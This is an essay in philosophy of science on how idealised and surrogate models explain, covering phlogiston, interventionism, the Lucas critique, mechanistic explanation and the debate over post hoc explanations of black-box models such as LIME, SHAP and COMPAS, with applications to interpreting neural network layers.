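In the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from things as they burned. Charcoal leaves little ash, so they thought it was rich in phlogiston. When they heated a metal in air, it crumbled into a powder called a calx because, they thought, it had lost its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal turned it back into metal, supposedly because the charcoal gave it phlogiston. Phlogiston does not exist. The metal combines with oxygen from the air, and charcoal restores it by taking the oxygen away.

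The theory also led to successful experiments. Joseph Priestley came to believe that "inflammable air", which we now call hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, a calx should absorb the gas and become a metal. In the early 1780s he used a burning lens to heat a calx of lead in the gas, and the gas disappeared as lead formed.

If falsehoods can give understanding, the phlogiston theory seems to have given it. Chemists found the theory intelligible and could use it to anticipate outcomes without calculation. By de Regt's criteria, they understood burning as long as the theory fitted the observations they had. He can accept this because he thinks understanding is a skill that depends on its historical period, but anyone who thinks understanding must be about how the world works will find this conclusion too generous.

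Elgin has another argument against phlogiston. She holds that theories containing felicitous falsehoods have testable consequences, so the facts can defeat them, and that understanding must be grounded in fact and responsive to evidence. The weight of a calx was evidence against phlogiston, because 100 grams of tin produces about 127 grams of calx even though the tin was supposed to have lost phlogiston. Some chemists responded by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight. By contrast, a physicist who treats gas molecules as points already knows that the assumption is false, and she drops it when the gas is dense enough for it to cause errors.

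Elgin's exemplification condition doesn't completely exclude phlogiston theory, though. The theory treated burning, rusting and breathing as processes of one kind, which they are. Many of its claims become true if we replace "loses phlogiston" with "gains oxygen". So Elgin should probably say that Priestley understood something about how burning and rusting are related, but did not understand why a metal gains weight when it becomes a calx.

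Someone who thinks that understanding requires truth can say the same for a simpler reason. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that even Elgin's own view is best read as saying that the falsehoods in a model are valuable only as a means of access to truths the model also contains. On this reading, phlogiston theory gave understanding only as far as its true parts went. This seems the better answer, because Elgin needs the model to share a feature with the facts, and that means the model is right about that feature.

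### A model that is the explanation and a model that leads to one

In *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, Lawler and Sullivan distinguish two meanings of "the model explains the phenomenon". In a model explanation, the core of what is true according to the model is the same as the core of the explanation. In a model-induced explanation, building or using the model was a decisive part of reaching the explanation, but the explanation need not mention the model. They develop this from *How Are Models and Explanations Related?*, in which Yasha Rohwer and Collin Rice distinguish a model that is an explanation from one that produces understanding related to it.

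One of Lawler and Sullivan's cases is the honeybee, which often flies home before its honey stomach is full. Suppose, for illustration, that a bee takes 10 minutes and uses 5 joules to gather half a load, which provides 50 joules. A full load provides 100 joules but takes 16 minutes, and the bee uses 12 joules because it flies for longer with more weight. The full load yields more net energy per minute (5.5 joules against 4.5), but the half load yields more net energy per joule spent (9 joules against about 7.3). Biologists concluded that bees maximise net energy per joule spent, and so stop early.

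They reached this conclusion with a model that assumes an arbitrarily large population of bees whose generations never overlap. Lawler and Sullivan point out that the explanation includes the trade-off between efficiency and speed, which real bees face, but neither of these assumptions.

Physicists modelling ocean waves often assume that the ocean is infinitely deep, which makes a wave 100 metres long travel at about 12.5 metres per second. The true speed is within a quarter of a per cent of this in water 50 metres deep, but is about 6.9 metres per second in water 5 metres deep. An explanation of waves on the open ocean therefore needs to say only that the water is deep enough for the exact depth not to matter. Rohwer and Rice tried to add this true statement to the model. Lawler and Sullivan object that physicists don't change their models in this way, so the statement belongs to the explanation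 and need not belong to the model. They still count this as a model explanation because they think the explanation and the model share a core.

They admit that they have no full account of what belongs to the core. But they conclude that the bee model, the lattice gas and the wave models of rainbows only lead us to explanations. If so, these models give us no reason to think that an explanation can contain falsehoods. This doesn't refute Elgin or de Regt, who are mainly interested in understanding, but it leaves them with Sullivan and Khalifa's question of whether the falsehoods add to understanding or are merely convenient.

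### A substitute as an explanation or as a guide

A researcher who replaces a layer of a language model may present the substitute as the explanation. If she does, its core has to be true of the network. For example, if her explanation consists of ten of the substitute's units and the connections between them, the original layer has to contain something that corresponds to each unit and has the same effects, as on Strevens's view.

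She can claim less and use the substitute as a guide. It might suggest that a certain pattern of activity in the original layer responds to French and raises the scores of French words. She can state this without mentioning the substitute and test it by changing the activity in the original layer. If the claim passes, the substitute's other errors don't count against it, just as the infinite population doesn't count against the explanation of the bees. But the test supports only the claim she tested, so if she has checked two of the ten units, her claims about the other eight are still guesses.

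Batterman and Rice's defence of minimal models helps her less than it may seem. To defend the substitute as a caricature whose errors are irrelevant, she would need an argument like the one for fluids, showing which details of the layer don't matter. Matching the layer's outputs on a sample of texts doesn't show this. Her aim also differs from the physicists', because she examines the substitute's units to learn what happens inside the network, whereas nobody studies collisions in the lattice gas to learn how water molecules collide.

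Elgin's account suits her purpose better, but it requires her to know which features the substitute shares with the layer, and one successful intervention may not be enough to show that. Priestley changed the gas around the calx and got the metal he expected, but he wrongly thought the calx had absorbed the hydrogen. The hydrogen had in fact taken oxygen out of the calx and formed water. Both accounts predict the metal, but they predict different weights. By Priestley's account, the calx should have gained weight, but a hundred grams of the red calx of lead yields only about 91 grams of lead.

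## The view that a model explains by answering what-if questions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that to explain something is to show what it depends on. Someone who can explain the pressure of a gas can also answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", such as what the pressure would have been in a vessel half the size. On this account, which philosophers call interventionism, an idealised model explains if it can be used to answer such questions correctly, however false it is in other respects. By this standard, Priestley's theory did well at predicting what would happen to a calx heated in hydrogen but badly at predicting how the calx's weight would change.

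### What counts as an intervention

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height depends on how much water and fertiliser it gets:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

U stands for unknown sources of error. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, three more litres would have made the plant about 6 centimetres taller. A gardener who wants to check this has to change the water in a way that reveals the effect of water alone. Woodward's 2003 definition of an intervention spells out what that takes:

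- The change has to alter how much water the plant gets.
- It has to override whatever normally settles the amount, so the gardener keeps the rain off.
- It can affect the height only by way of the water. A high-pressure hose that damages the plant doesn't qualify.
- It can't go along with some other cause of height. If she gives the extra water to the plants in the sunniest bed, she can't tell the effect of water from the effect of sunlight.

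An intervention doesn't require a person, since a burst pipe could meet all four conditions. The change doesn't have to be possible in practice either. Nobody can move the moon, but Newton's theory implies that it would raise tides with about eight times the force if it were half as far away, and this is part of how the theory explains tides. Interventionists can therefore accept that astronomers explain exploding stars without being able to control them.

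A researcher who overwrites one activation in a neural network easily meets the conditions. She has to be more careful if she tests a single French unit by copying a whole layer's activity from a French text into an English one, because everything else that differs between the two texts also changes and may affect the output by other routes.

### Invariance and depth

Many philosophers have thought that explanations must rest on laws of nature, which have no exceptions. The plant equation gives us information about what the height depends on, even though it fails in a flooded field and so is not a law. Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, therefore asks for invariance instead of lawfulness. A generalisation is invariant if it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees and allows exceptions.

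The changes that matter most are interventions on the variables in the generalisation. The plant equation would still hold if the price of tea in China changed, but that doesn't distinguish it from anything else that is true of the plant.

Hitchcock and Woodward measure the depth of an explanation by the range of changes its generalisation survives. They care about other possible states of the same system, rather than how many other systems it covers. Galileo's law of falling bodies relates the height of a fall in metres to its duration in seconds:

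h = 4.9t²

A stone dropped from 20 metres therefore lands after about 2 seconds. The law survives changes in the height, as long as the height is small compared with the earth's radius. It would not survive a change in the earth's mass, because the number 4.9 depends on that mass. Newton's laws make the dependence explicit:

h = GMt²/2R²

Here G is the gravitational constant, and M and R are the planet's mass and radius. The same fall would take about 3.3 seconds on Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward think making a hidden variable explicit like this is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

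Hitchcock and Woodward also object to generalisations that hold only at scattered points. The equation h + (h − 5)(h − 20) = 4.9t² agrees with Galileo's law only for falls of 5 and 20 metres. For a fall of 30 metres, it gives about 7.6 seconds, but the stone takes about 2.5. They compare such an equation to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day, and suggest that an explanatory generalisation should hold for every value in some neighbourhood of the actual one. Testing a substitute at two or three settings of a unit does not show that it meets this condition.

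How someone sets a variable can also matter. A plant that gets its whole season's water on the last day won't grow as tall as one that gets the same amount week by week, so total water is too coarse a variable. An equation with a separate term for each week would hold for more ways of watering.

A deeper explanation can be less accurate, as Hitchcock and Woodward acknowledge. A theory of plant growth with many more variables may predict this plant's height less accurately than the simple equation does. Similarly, a substitute that reproduces a layer's outputs more closely does not necessarily explain the network more deeply.

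### Which handles an idealisation must keep

A causal handle is a variable in a model that corresponds to something changeable in the target, and changing that thing has the effects the model implies. Tilt is a causal handle in the frictionless plane model. Raising the tilt from 30 to 45 degrees increases the block's acceleration by 2.0 metres per second squared in the model and by 2.1 on a slippery plane (μ = 0.05). The model's error in this difference is smaller than its error in either acceleration.

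The model has no variable for friction, though. Covering the plane in sandpaper (μ = 0.5) would reduce the acceleration at 30 degrees to about 0.7 m/s², but the model would still give 4.9. So this false model can explain why a block accelerates faster on a steeper plane, but not why it accelerates more slowly on sandpaper.

For an interventionist, an idealised model must therefore keep every variable whose changes the explanation is about, and give each roughly the right effect on the phenomenon over the relevant range of changes. It can omit or distort anything else, provided that its answers about those changes remain good. Unlike Strevens's requirement, this one doesn't directly concern whether the omitted factors made a difference. Friction makes a difference to the block's acceleration, but the frictionless model still gives a good answer about the effect of tilt.

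### A pigeon that pecks at red

There may be several true ways to describe a cause, and a modeller has to choose among them. In an example from Stephen Yablo, someone has trained a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that it pecked because the target was scarlet or because the target was red, and Yablo thinks that "red" is better. On his view, a good cause is proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough detail and no more. "Red" meets his two conditions:

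- If the target had been coloured without being red, the pigeon would not have pecked.
- If the target had been red without being scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked.

"Scarlet" fails because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, agrees that "red" is the better answer but thinks that "scarlet" is also true. It meets his minimal condition for causation, that some intervention on the cause would change the effect, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking. But "scarlet" leaves out the other shades that would produce pecking. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree, and holds that among the true causal claims we can formulate about an effect, we should prefer those that more fully show what the effect depends on.

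Woodward adopted this version after Laura Franklin-Hall found a counterexample to an earlier one. She imagined a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so every change in the variable changes whether it pecks, as Woodward's earlier condition required. But the variable provides no information about crimson or green.

A complete list of shades, marked to show which ones the pigeon pecks at, meets Woodward's revised condition as well as "red" does. Proportionality therefore permits the coarser variable without requiring it. The choice of variable also depends on the effect being explained. If the pigeon pecked faster at brighter shades, "red" would be too coarse to explain its speed.

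Franklin-Hall also worried that proportionality would favour lumping causes together. Suppose tickling the pigeon's chin or electrically stimulating its brain also makes it peck. A single variable, "red target or tickling or stimulation", would cover more cases of pecking but explain none of them well. Woodward replies that the three causes are distinct variables because an experimenter can set each one independently. A blindfold would stop the pigeon responding to red but not to tickling, and the lumped variable can't represent this.

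The same reply applies to a replacement model that uses one unit for two ways of recognising French, by accents and by common short words, because the model gives no way to intervene on accent recognition separately.

True causal claims can also differ in stability. A causal relationship is stable if it would still hold under different background conditions. If the pigeon pecks at red targets whether it is hungry or full, the relationship between red and pecking is more stable than if it pecks only when hungry. Hitchcock and Woodward trace instability to missing variables. If hunger matters, a generalisation that leaves it out will fail when the pigeon has just eaten.

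### When detail can go

A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and it takes six numbers to give the position and velocity of each. Changing these numbers can change the pressure, but almost any change that keeps the temperature, volume and amount of gas fixed leaves the pressure the same.

Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Detailed variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on some coarser variables, when three things are true:

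- Interventions on the coarser variables can change the effect.
- Interventions on the detailed variables can change it too.
- If someone holds the coarser variables fixed, further changes in the detail that are consistent with those values do not change the effect.

A model can then leave out the detail without losing any information about what the effect depends on. Woodward claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than a detailed one.

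He accepts that complete irrelevance may be uncommon. For example, if all the molecules in a box travelled straight back and forth between the same two walls, they would exert no pressure on the other four. He thinks it is often enough for the detail to be irrelevant in almost all cases, or within a large range that includes the likely ones.

Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger claim than that different arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. Suppose two French texts produce different activity in a layer but the same value for the substitute's French unit, and the network favours French words equally in both. The difference in detail didn't matter in this case, but the researcher can leave the detail out of her explanation only if the same holds for nearly all the activity that corresponds to that value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop a formal version of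 this comparison between a simple model and a detailed one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

A trained neural network may have no coarser variables that make the rest of its activity irrelevant, even if a researcher needs a short explanation. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff on what they call "model chaos", in which nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. Physics avoids this because what happens at one scale is often largely independent of the details at another. Nobody has shown that this independence always holds in trained neural networks.

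Woodward thinks an explanation has to show what the phenomenon depends on. He therefore does not accept that the full set of weights is the best explanation, even though it settles the answer to every what-if question. In the 1950s, for example, Richard Feynman remarked that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons in a superconductor. The explanation came when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer worked out which factors superconductivity depended on.

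Neural networks are a harder case for Woodward than superconductors, because a researcher can run the network after any change and see what happens. He also allows that someone can display a derivation that no human can follow. A printout of every step in the network's computation might therefore count as an explanation by his standard, even though having it wouldn't enable anyone to understand the network.

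### An inflation model that fails when a government uses it

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the statistical models governments used to compare policies were unsuited to the job, even when they forecast well. A small example shows why. The output gap is the percentage by which an economy's output exceeds its normal level. Suppose that it follows this rule:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

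Firms that see prices rise faster than they expected mistake this for higher demand for their own goods, so they produce more. For years, everyone has expected inflation of 2 per cent. An economist who has no data on expectations fits an equation to inflation and output, and gets:

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The equation fits the data perfectly. It implies that 6 per cent inflation would produce an output gap of 2 per cent, so the government aims for 6 per cent every year. Output rises at first, but then people learn to expect the higher inflation.

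| Inflation | Expected inflation | Gap from the fitted equation | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 6% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Between 1962 and 1975, inflation rose from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If higher inflation reliably raised output, unemployment should have fallen, but it rose from about 5.5 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. The jump in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 also contributed.

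The fitted equation captures more than a correlation like the one between barometers and storms. If the central bank surprised everyone with a few months of 3 per cent inflation, output would rise by half a per cent, as the equation implies. An economist who ran this experiment could report a successful intervention, but the equation would still be useless for the policy it was meant to guide.

The simplified rule fails because its −1 is really −0.5 times the expected inflation of 2 per cent, much as Galileo's 4.9 implicitly depends on the mass of the earth. The announcement of the policy changes expected inflation as well as actual inflation, so it affects output by a second route, as the hose affected the plant. Hitchcock and Woodward would make expected inflation a variable, which restores the original rule. That rule correctly implies that steady inflation of 6 per cent brings no lasting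 gain in output.

Even the original rule may not hold under every policy. In 1973 Lucas compared 18 countries and found that extra spending initially raised output substantially in the United States, where prices were fairly stable, but had no discernible effect on it in Argentina, where they were volatile. If he was right, the 0.5 also depends on how a government has behaved in the past. Lucas wanted economists to base their models on things that policy changes don't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

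### Do a model's variables have to match real parts?

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, points out that a model can reproduce what a system does without explaining it. Ptolemy's models trace the planets' paths through the night sky but do not explain them. A machine built from construction toys can match people at noughts and crosses, but a blueprint of its gears does not explain how people play.

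As a mechanist, Craver thinks that explaining how a system works requires describing its parts, what they do and how they are organised. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turn this into a requirement on models, known as model-to-mechanism mapping. A model explains only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those components. Otherwise, they argue, the model only redescribes the phenomenon.

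Philosophers have argued over how much detail a model needs to explain in this way. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations describe how sodium and potassium cross the fibre's membrane at rates that depend on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that the pulse would travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. But they had fitted the rates to their measurements without knowing which molecules let sodium and potassium through.

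Craver has argued that the model's explanation is deficient because it reveals too little about those molecules. Levy replies in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* that the omission is deliberate, and that the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many smaller events. An interventionist can add that the model correctly predicts the effects of some interventions, for example that the pulse gets smaller if there is less sodium outside the fibre.

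Woodward's *Explanation in Neurobiology* (2014) examines the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic explanations in these terms. In the 2017 version, he discusses models of how people retrieve a whole memory from part of it. These models leave out many details of real neurons, but he thinks they may still explain retrieval if they accurately capture dependency relations in real neural structures. He argues that mechanists are wrong to treat a lack of mechanistic detail as a failure to explain.

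Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, think this dispute is largely a misunderstanding. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps explain why it popped, because heating the gas made it expand. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only states more precisely that they do. Explaining that requires mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver say mechanists like them accept Woodward's account of causes and require a mapping only when someone wants to explain how a system works inside. They don't require the model to include every detail.

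This seems right, and it shows the limits of what a surrogate can explain. A surrogate fitted to a network's inputs and outputs can explain that the network continued a text in French because the user wrote in French, and it can correctly predict what would have happened if the text had been in English. But it can't explain how the network recognises French. To explain that, a surrogate needs variables that correspond to something inside the network, as on Strevens's view. Such a variable could correspond to a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons, provided that a researcher can change the pattern and get the effects the surrogate implies.

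### Five kinds of handle

Calling a substitute explanatory is uninformative until someone specifies which changes it gets right. For a neural network, these are the ones to check:

- Inputs. If someone translates the text into English, the substitute's output should change as the network's does.
- Single internal variables. If a researcher changes the activity that corresponds to one of the substitute's units, the network should respond as the substitute implies.
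- Combinations of internal variables. Suppose a network's score for French is the larger of two activations, both equal to 3. Setting either one to 0 leaves the score at 3, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered.
- Conditions outside the original data. A substitute fitted to news articles may go wrong on computer code, just as the inflation equation went wrong once people stopped expecting 2 per cent.
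- Further change in the system itself. Engineers may retrain the network after the researcher has studied it. This alters the weights, so a substitute that passed every other test may no longer describe the network, just as Lucas's comparison suggests that the 0.5 would change in a country whose prices became volatile.

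## The objection that a substitute model explains only itself

Banks, hospitals and courts use some models, known as black boxes, whose workings the people affected can't follow. Computer scientists have developed surrogate models to explain the decisions of black boxes, such as why someone was refused a loan. They call this field explainable AI, or XAI, and call its explanations "post hoc" because they come after the decision. Critics object that such a surrogate explains only itself.

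### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black box models "must be wrong." An explanation that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box and make it unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong about some inputs. If it disagrees with the black box 10 per cent of the time, someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

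This argument applies only to explanations that try to reproduce every decision. A bank that tells an applicant "your name made no difference" isn't trying to do that, and its statement may be completely true. Anyone who can run the black box can also easily check whether the surrogate disagrees with it in the case they care about, by comparing the two outputs.

Rudin's better argument, which she also considers more important, is that a surrogate can match a black box's outputs while using completely different variables. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. In Rudin's data, both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly accurately by using race. It would then explain a black man's high score by his race, which the model did not use. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries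 of predictions" instead of explanations.

This argument also reveals a problem with the first one, because a surrogate could match every output of the black box and still work differently. For example, one program can square 3 by multiplying 3 by 3, and another by adding the first three odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5. The two methods give the same result for every whole number.

### Fitting a surrogate to outputs

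Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods, in 2016. To explain why a black box refused a loan, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the application, for example with a higher income or a smaller debt.
2. It runs the black box on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple linear equation to the results.

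If f is the black box, g is the linear equation and w(z) is the weight of copy z, LIME looks for the g that makes this sum small without using many variables:

Σ w(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The applicant then sees which variables had the largest effect in the equation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to show that one classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

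LIME fits its equation only to the black box's outputs, so the equation can be no more informative than those outputs. A high rate of agreement between the two models is weak evidence that their outputs depend on the same factors. If a bank's model approves nine applications in ten, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 90 per cent of the time but is wrong about every refusal, and refusals are the decisions that people most want to understand.

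Even perfect agreement on the available data isn't enough. Suppose a program gives people a risk score by squaring their number of previous arrests. A researcher can't run the program, but she has records of its scores. Everyone in the records who lives in the north of the city has one arrest or none, and everyone in the south has two. She fits this surrogate:

score = arrests + 2 (if the person lives in the south)

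| District | Previous arrests | Program's score | Surrogate's score | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| North | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| South | 2 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| South | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |

The surrogate is right about everyone in the records, but it adds two points for living in the south, even though the program doesn't use addresses. The program's scores follow a curve, while the surrogate can only fit a straight line and uses the district to correct for the difference. The researcher would discover this if she could run the program on a southerner with one arrest. LIME has an advantage here because it creates new combinations of inputs, while someone with only the records is limited to the combinations in them.

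### The COMPAS risk score

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against black defendants. Part of its evidence was a linear model of the COMPAS scores, in which race still predicted the score after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that ProPublica wrongly concluded from this that COMPAS itself depended on race. She thinks COMPAS is nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Race may have made up for effects of age and criminal history that the linear model missed, as the district did in the example above.

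ProPublica had other evidence, though. Its reporters acknowledged that race was not one of the questions used to produce the score, but they also compared the errors that COMPAS made in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who had no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the black defendants and 23 per cent of the white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Both sides could be right, because when two groups have different arrest rates, a score that means the same for both will usually produce more of these errors for one of them.

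Rudin's objection therefore undermines a claim about how COMPAS works but doesn't settle whether COMPAS is unfair. Even the claim about how it works may be partly right. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which Rudin says might include socio-economic information, and some of these could act as stand-ins for race. The linear model can't distinguish their effect from that of a nonlinear relationship.

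Rudin would rather replace black boxes than explain them. The CORELS algorithm produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. The rules don't explain COMPAS, but they don't need to if courts use them instead. Replacement is a good solution when a simple model does the job equally well, but it doesn't help with a large language model, because nobody has an equally capable model that a person can read.

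### Fleisher's reply

Other critics compare surrogates to people who invent a respectable reason for something they have already done. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the algorithms that produce post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design". In earlier work, Babic and colleagues argued that these explanations give only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that one understands the black box better. The philosopher Will Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection, and gives what he thinks is its best version:

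- A surrogate does not compute the same function as the black box.
- A surrogate is not perfectly faithful, so its outputs sometimes differ from the black box's.
- A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts that surrogate models lack perfect fidelity to the original model and don't use a similar algorithm, but denies that this prevents understanding, because idealised models in science have the same faults. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with other bats that failed to find any that night. Biologists explain this with a game in which pairs of players meet repeatedly and do best by returning favours. The model falsely assumes that the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually, but it still helps biologists understand how sharing could evolve. Fleisher concludes that understanding requires neither perfect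 fidelity nor a similar algorithm.

He also argues that LIME has three benefits of idealisation. Its equation is simple enough to read. It gives some variables no weight, which marks them as unimportant, much as Strevens thinks a physicist does by treating gas molecules as if they never interacted. And it covers only small changes to the application, so it focuses on the causal pattern that matters to the applicant, which is what Potochnik thinks idealisations are for. Fleisher admits that mere mistakes can also make a model simpler, so these benefits are only signs that a surrogate is a good idealisation, and it must still make accurate predictions.

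This is a good reply to the claim that explanations must be wrong, because it shows that a model can be wrong in some respects and still explain. It is less effective against Rudin's claim about different variables. The ideal gas law uses pressure, volume and temperature, which are real properties of a gas, whereas the surrogate in the city example explains scores by district, which the program doesn't use. A surrogate can use a different algorithm from the program and still be right about which inputs matter, but this one gets the inputs wrong.

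### Errors that no theory predicts

Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher that surrogates can in principle provide some understanding, but they think the comparison with idealised models in science has a weakness. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law will fail because they have a theory of what it leaves out. An economist who simplifies an economy chooses what to leave out, so she has some idea of when it might matter. With a neural network, they write, "we lack an independent grip on the target phenomenon." Nobody knows how the network turns inputs into outputs, so nobody can say what a surrogate leaves out or when the omission might matter. They return to the comparison in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025).

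Fleisher answers a similar worry by arguing that scientists are usually in the same position. They can understand bat evolution or climate change only through models, and they judge those models by how well they predict and explain. He admits that many current surrogates may not pass this test. For example, LIME often disagrees with SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the inputs.

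Unlike a climate scientist, someone with access to a black box can rerun it on any input and measure the surrogate's error directly. But measurements don't fully replace a theory. A physicist can use the van der Waals equation to estimate the ideal gas law's error in a vessel that nobody has filled. For a surrogate without such a theory, small errors on ten thousand ordinary loan applications are little evidence of how large its error will be on an unusual one. So Fleisher's analogy is reasonable within the tested range, but much weaker outside it.

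### Sullivan's SIDEs framework

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem and asks which falsehoods are acceptable. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, its modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

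SIDEs stands for "separating idealizations from deceptive explanations". The framework has five parts:

- Purpose: what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or getting it reversed.
- Idealization practice: the methods that produce the simplification, and what justifies them.
- Ideals: the values behind the practice, such as simplicity.
- Rules: tests of whether a surrogate lives up to those ideals.
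- User-facing explanations: what the people who receive the explanation are told, and whether it misleads them.

An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard for each part and the parts fit together. Sullivan applies the framework to LIME and SHAP, which are known as feature-importance methods because they rank the inputs by how much they mattered. She assumes that they aim at minimalist idealisation, as Strevens describes it, and considers three possible rules. In these, b is the black box and e is the surrogate:

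- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: removing any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged.
- Prob: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. LIME and SHAP might pass a probabilistic version of the rule, but Sullivan thinks even 80 per cent agreement may be too low to show that they have found the causes of a decision. An applicant may also want the actual reason for a refusal, not just the most probable one.

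Sullivan knew of no experimental test for elimination, but she doubted that LIME and SHAP reliably satisfy it. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that both methods can miss the feature that matters most. They built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but detected the artificial copies that the methods create and gave unbiased results for them. LIME was easy to fool because it tries new combinations of inputs.

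The city example suggests that elimination also needs a converse. The surrogate doesn't treat any feature as irrelevant, so it passes elimination without being tested. It also passes the map rule for everyone in the records, and fails only when someone includes a southerner with one arrest. A simpler check is to change each feature that the surrogate treats as relevant and see whether the black box's output ever changes. The surrogate fails this check because it treats district as relevant, but changing the district never changes the black box's output.

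Counterfactual methods have a different problem. They look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Supporters say such statements can't be false, because they come from the black box itself. Sullivan replies that the methods still have to select a few changes from many, so they depend on assumptions about which ones matter.

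Which changes matter depends on the explanation's purpose. To help the applicant understand the decision, it only has to be right about the black box, but to help her get the loan next time, it also has to be right about the world. Suppose it tells her to earn more, and she changes jobs to do so. The bank may refuse her again if it also prefers people who have been in their jobs for a long time. Sullivan cites a 2020 survey where Karimi and colleagues found that most work on this kind of advice does not aim to model how one feature affects another.

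Advice can also hide the reason for a decision. If the applicant's race was the main reason for the refusal, advice about her debt will not reveal this. Sullivan thinks giving her the advice can still be legitimate, as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the decision.

Sullivan suggests, among other remedies, using several methods together, as in multiple-models idealisation. Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME didn't work against SHAP, although their attack on SHAP also affected LIME. But using several methods requires a rule for combining conflicting answers, and too many explanations can confuse people. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if they share the same fault.

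### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work accepts much of the objection and claims less for surrogates. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) draws on constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory only has to be consistent with what people can observe. The paper requires a surrogate to reproduce every available observation of the black box, but does not claim that the surrogate shows how the black box actually reaches its outputs. The surrogate in the city example would meet this requirement until someone observed a southerner with one arrest. This weaker claim does not tell a refused applicant why the bank's model refused her.

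Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, focus instead on whether an AI system's decisions are justifiable. They distinguish the reasons that motivate a decision from the reasons that would justify it. A bank might be able to justify refusing an application without knowing how its model reached that decision. The justification could matter more to the applicant than an explanation, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

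Others, including Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2026), defend post hoc explanations, as in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that XAI methods can help scientists gain genuine understanding when used as part of a research process, but that their outputs should be testable. LIME's explanation about snow, for example, implies that the classifier will tend to mistake a husky on snow for a wolf, and researchers can check this with new photographs.

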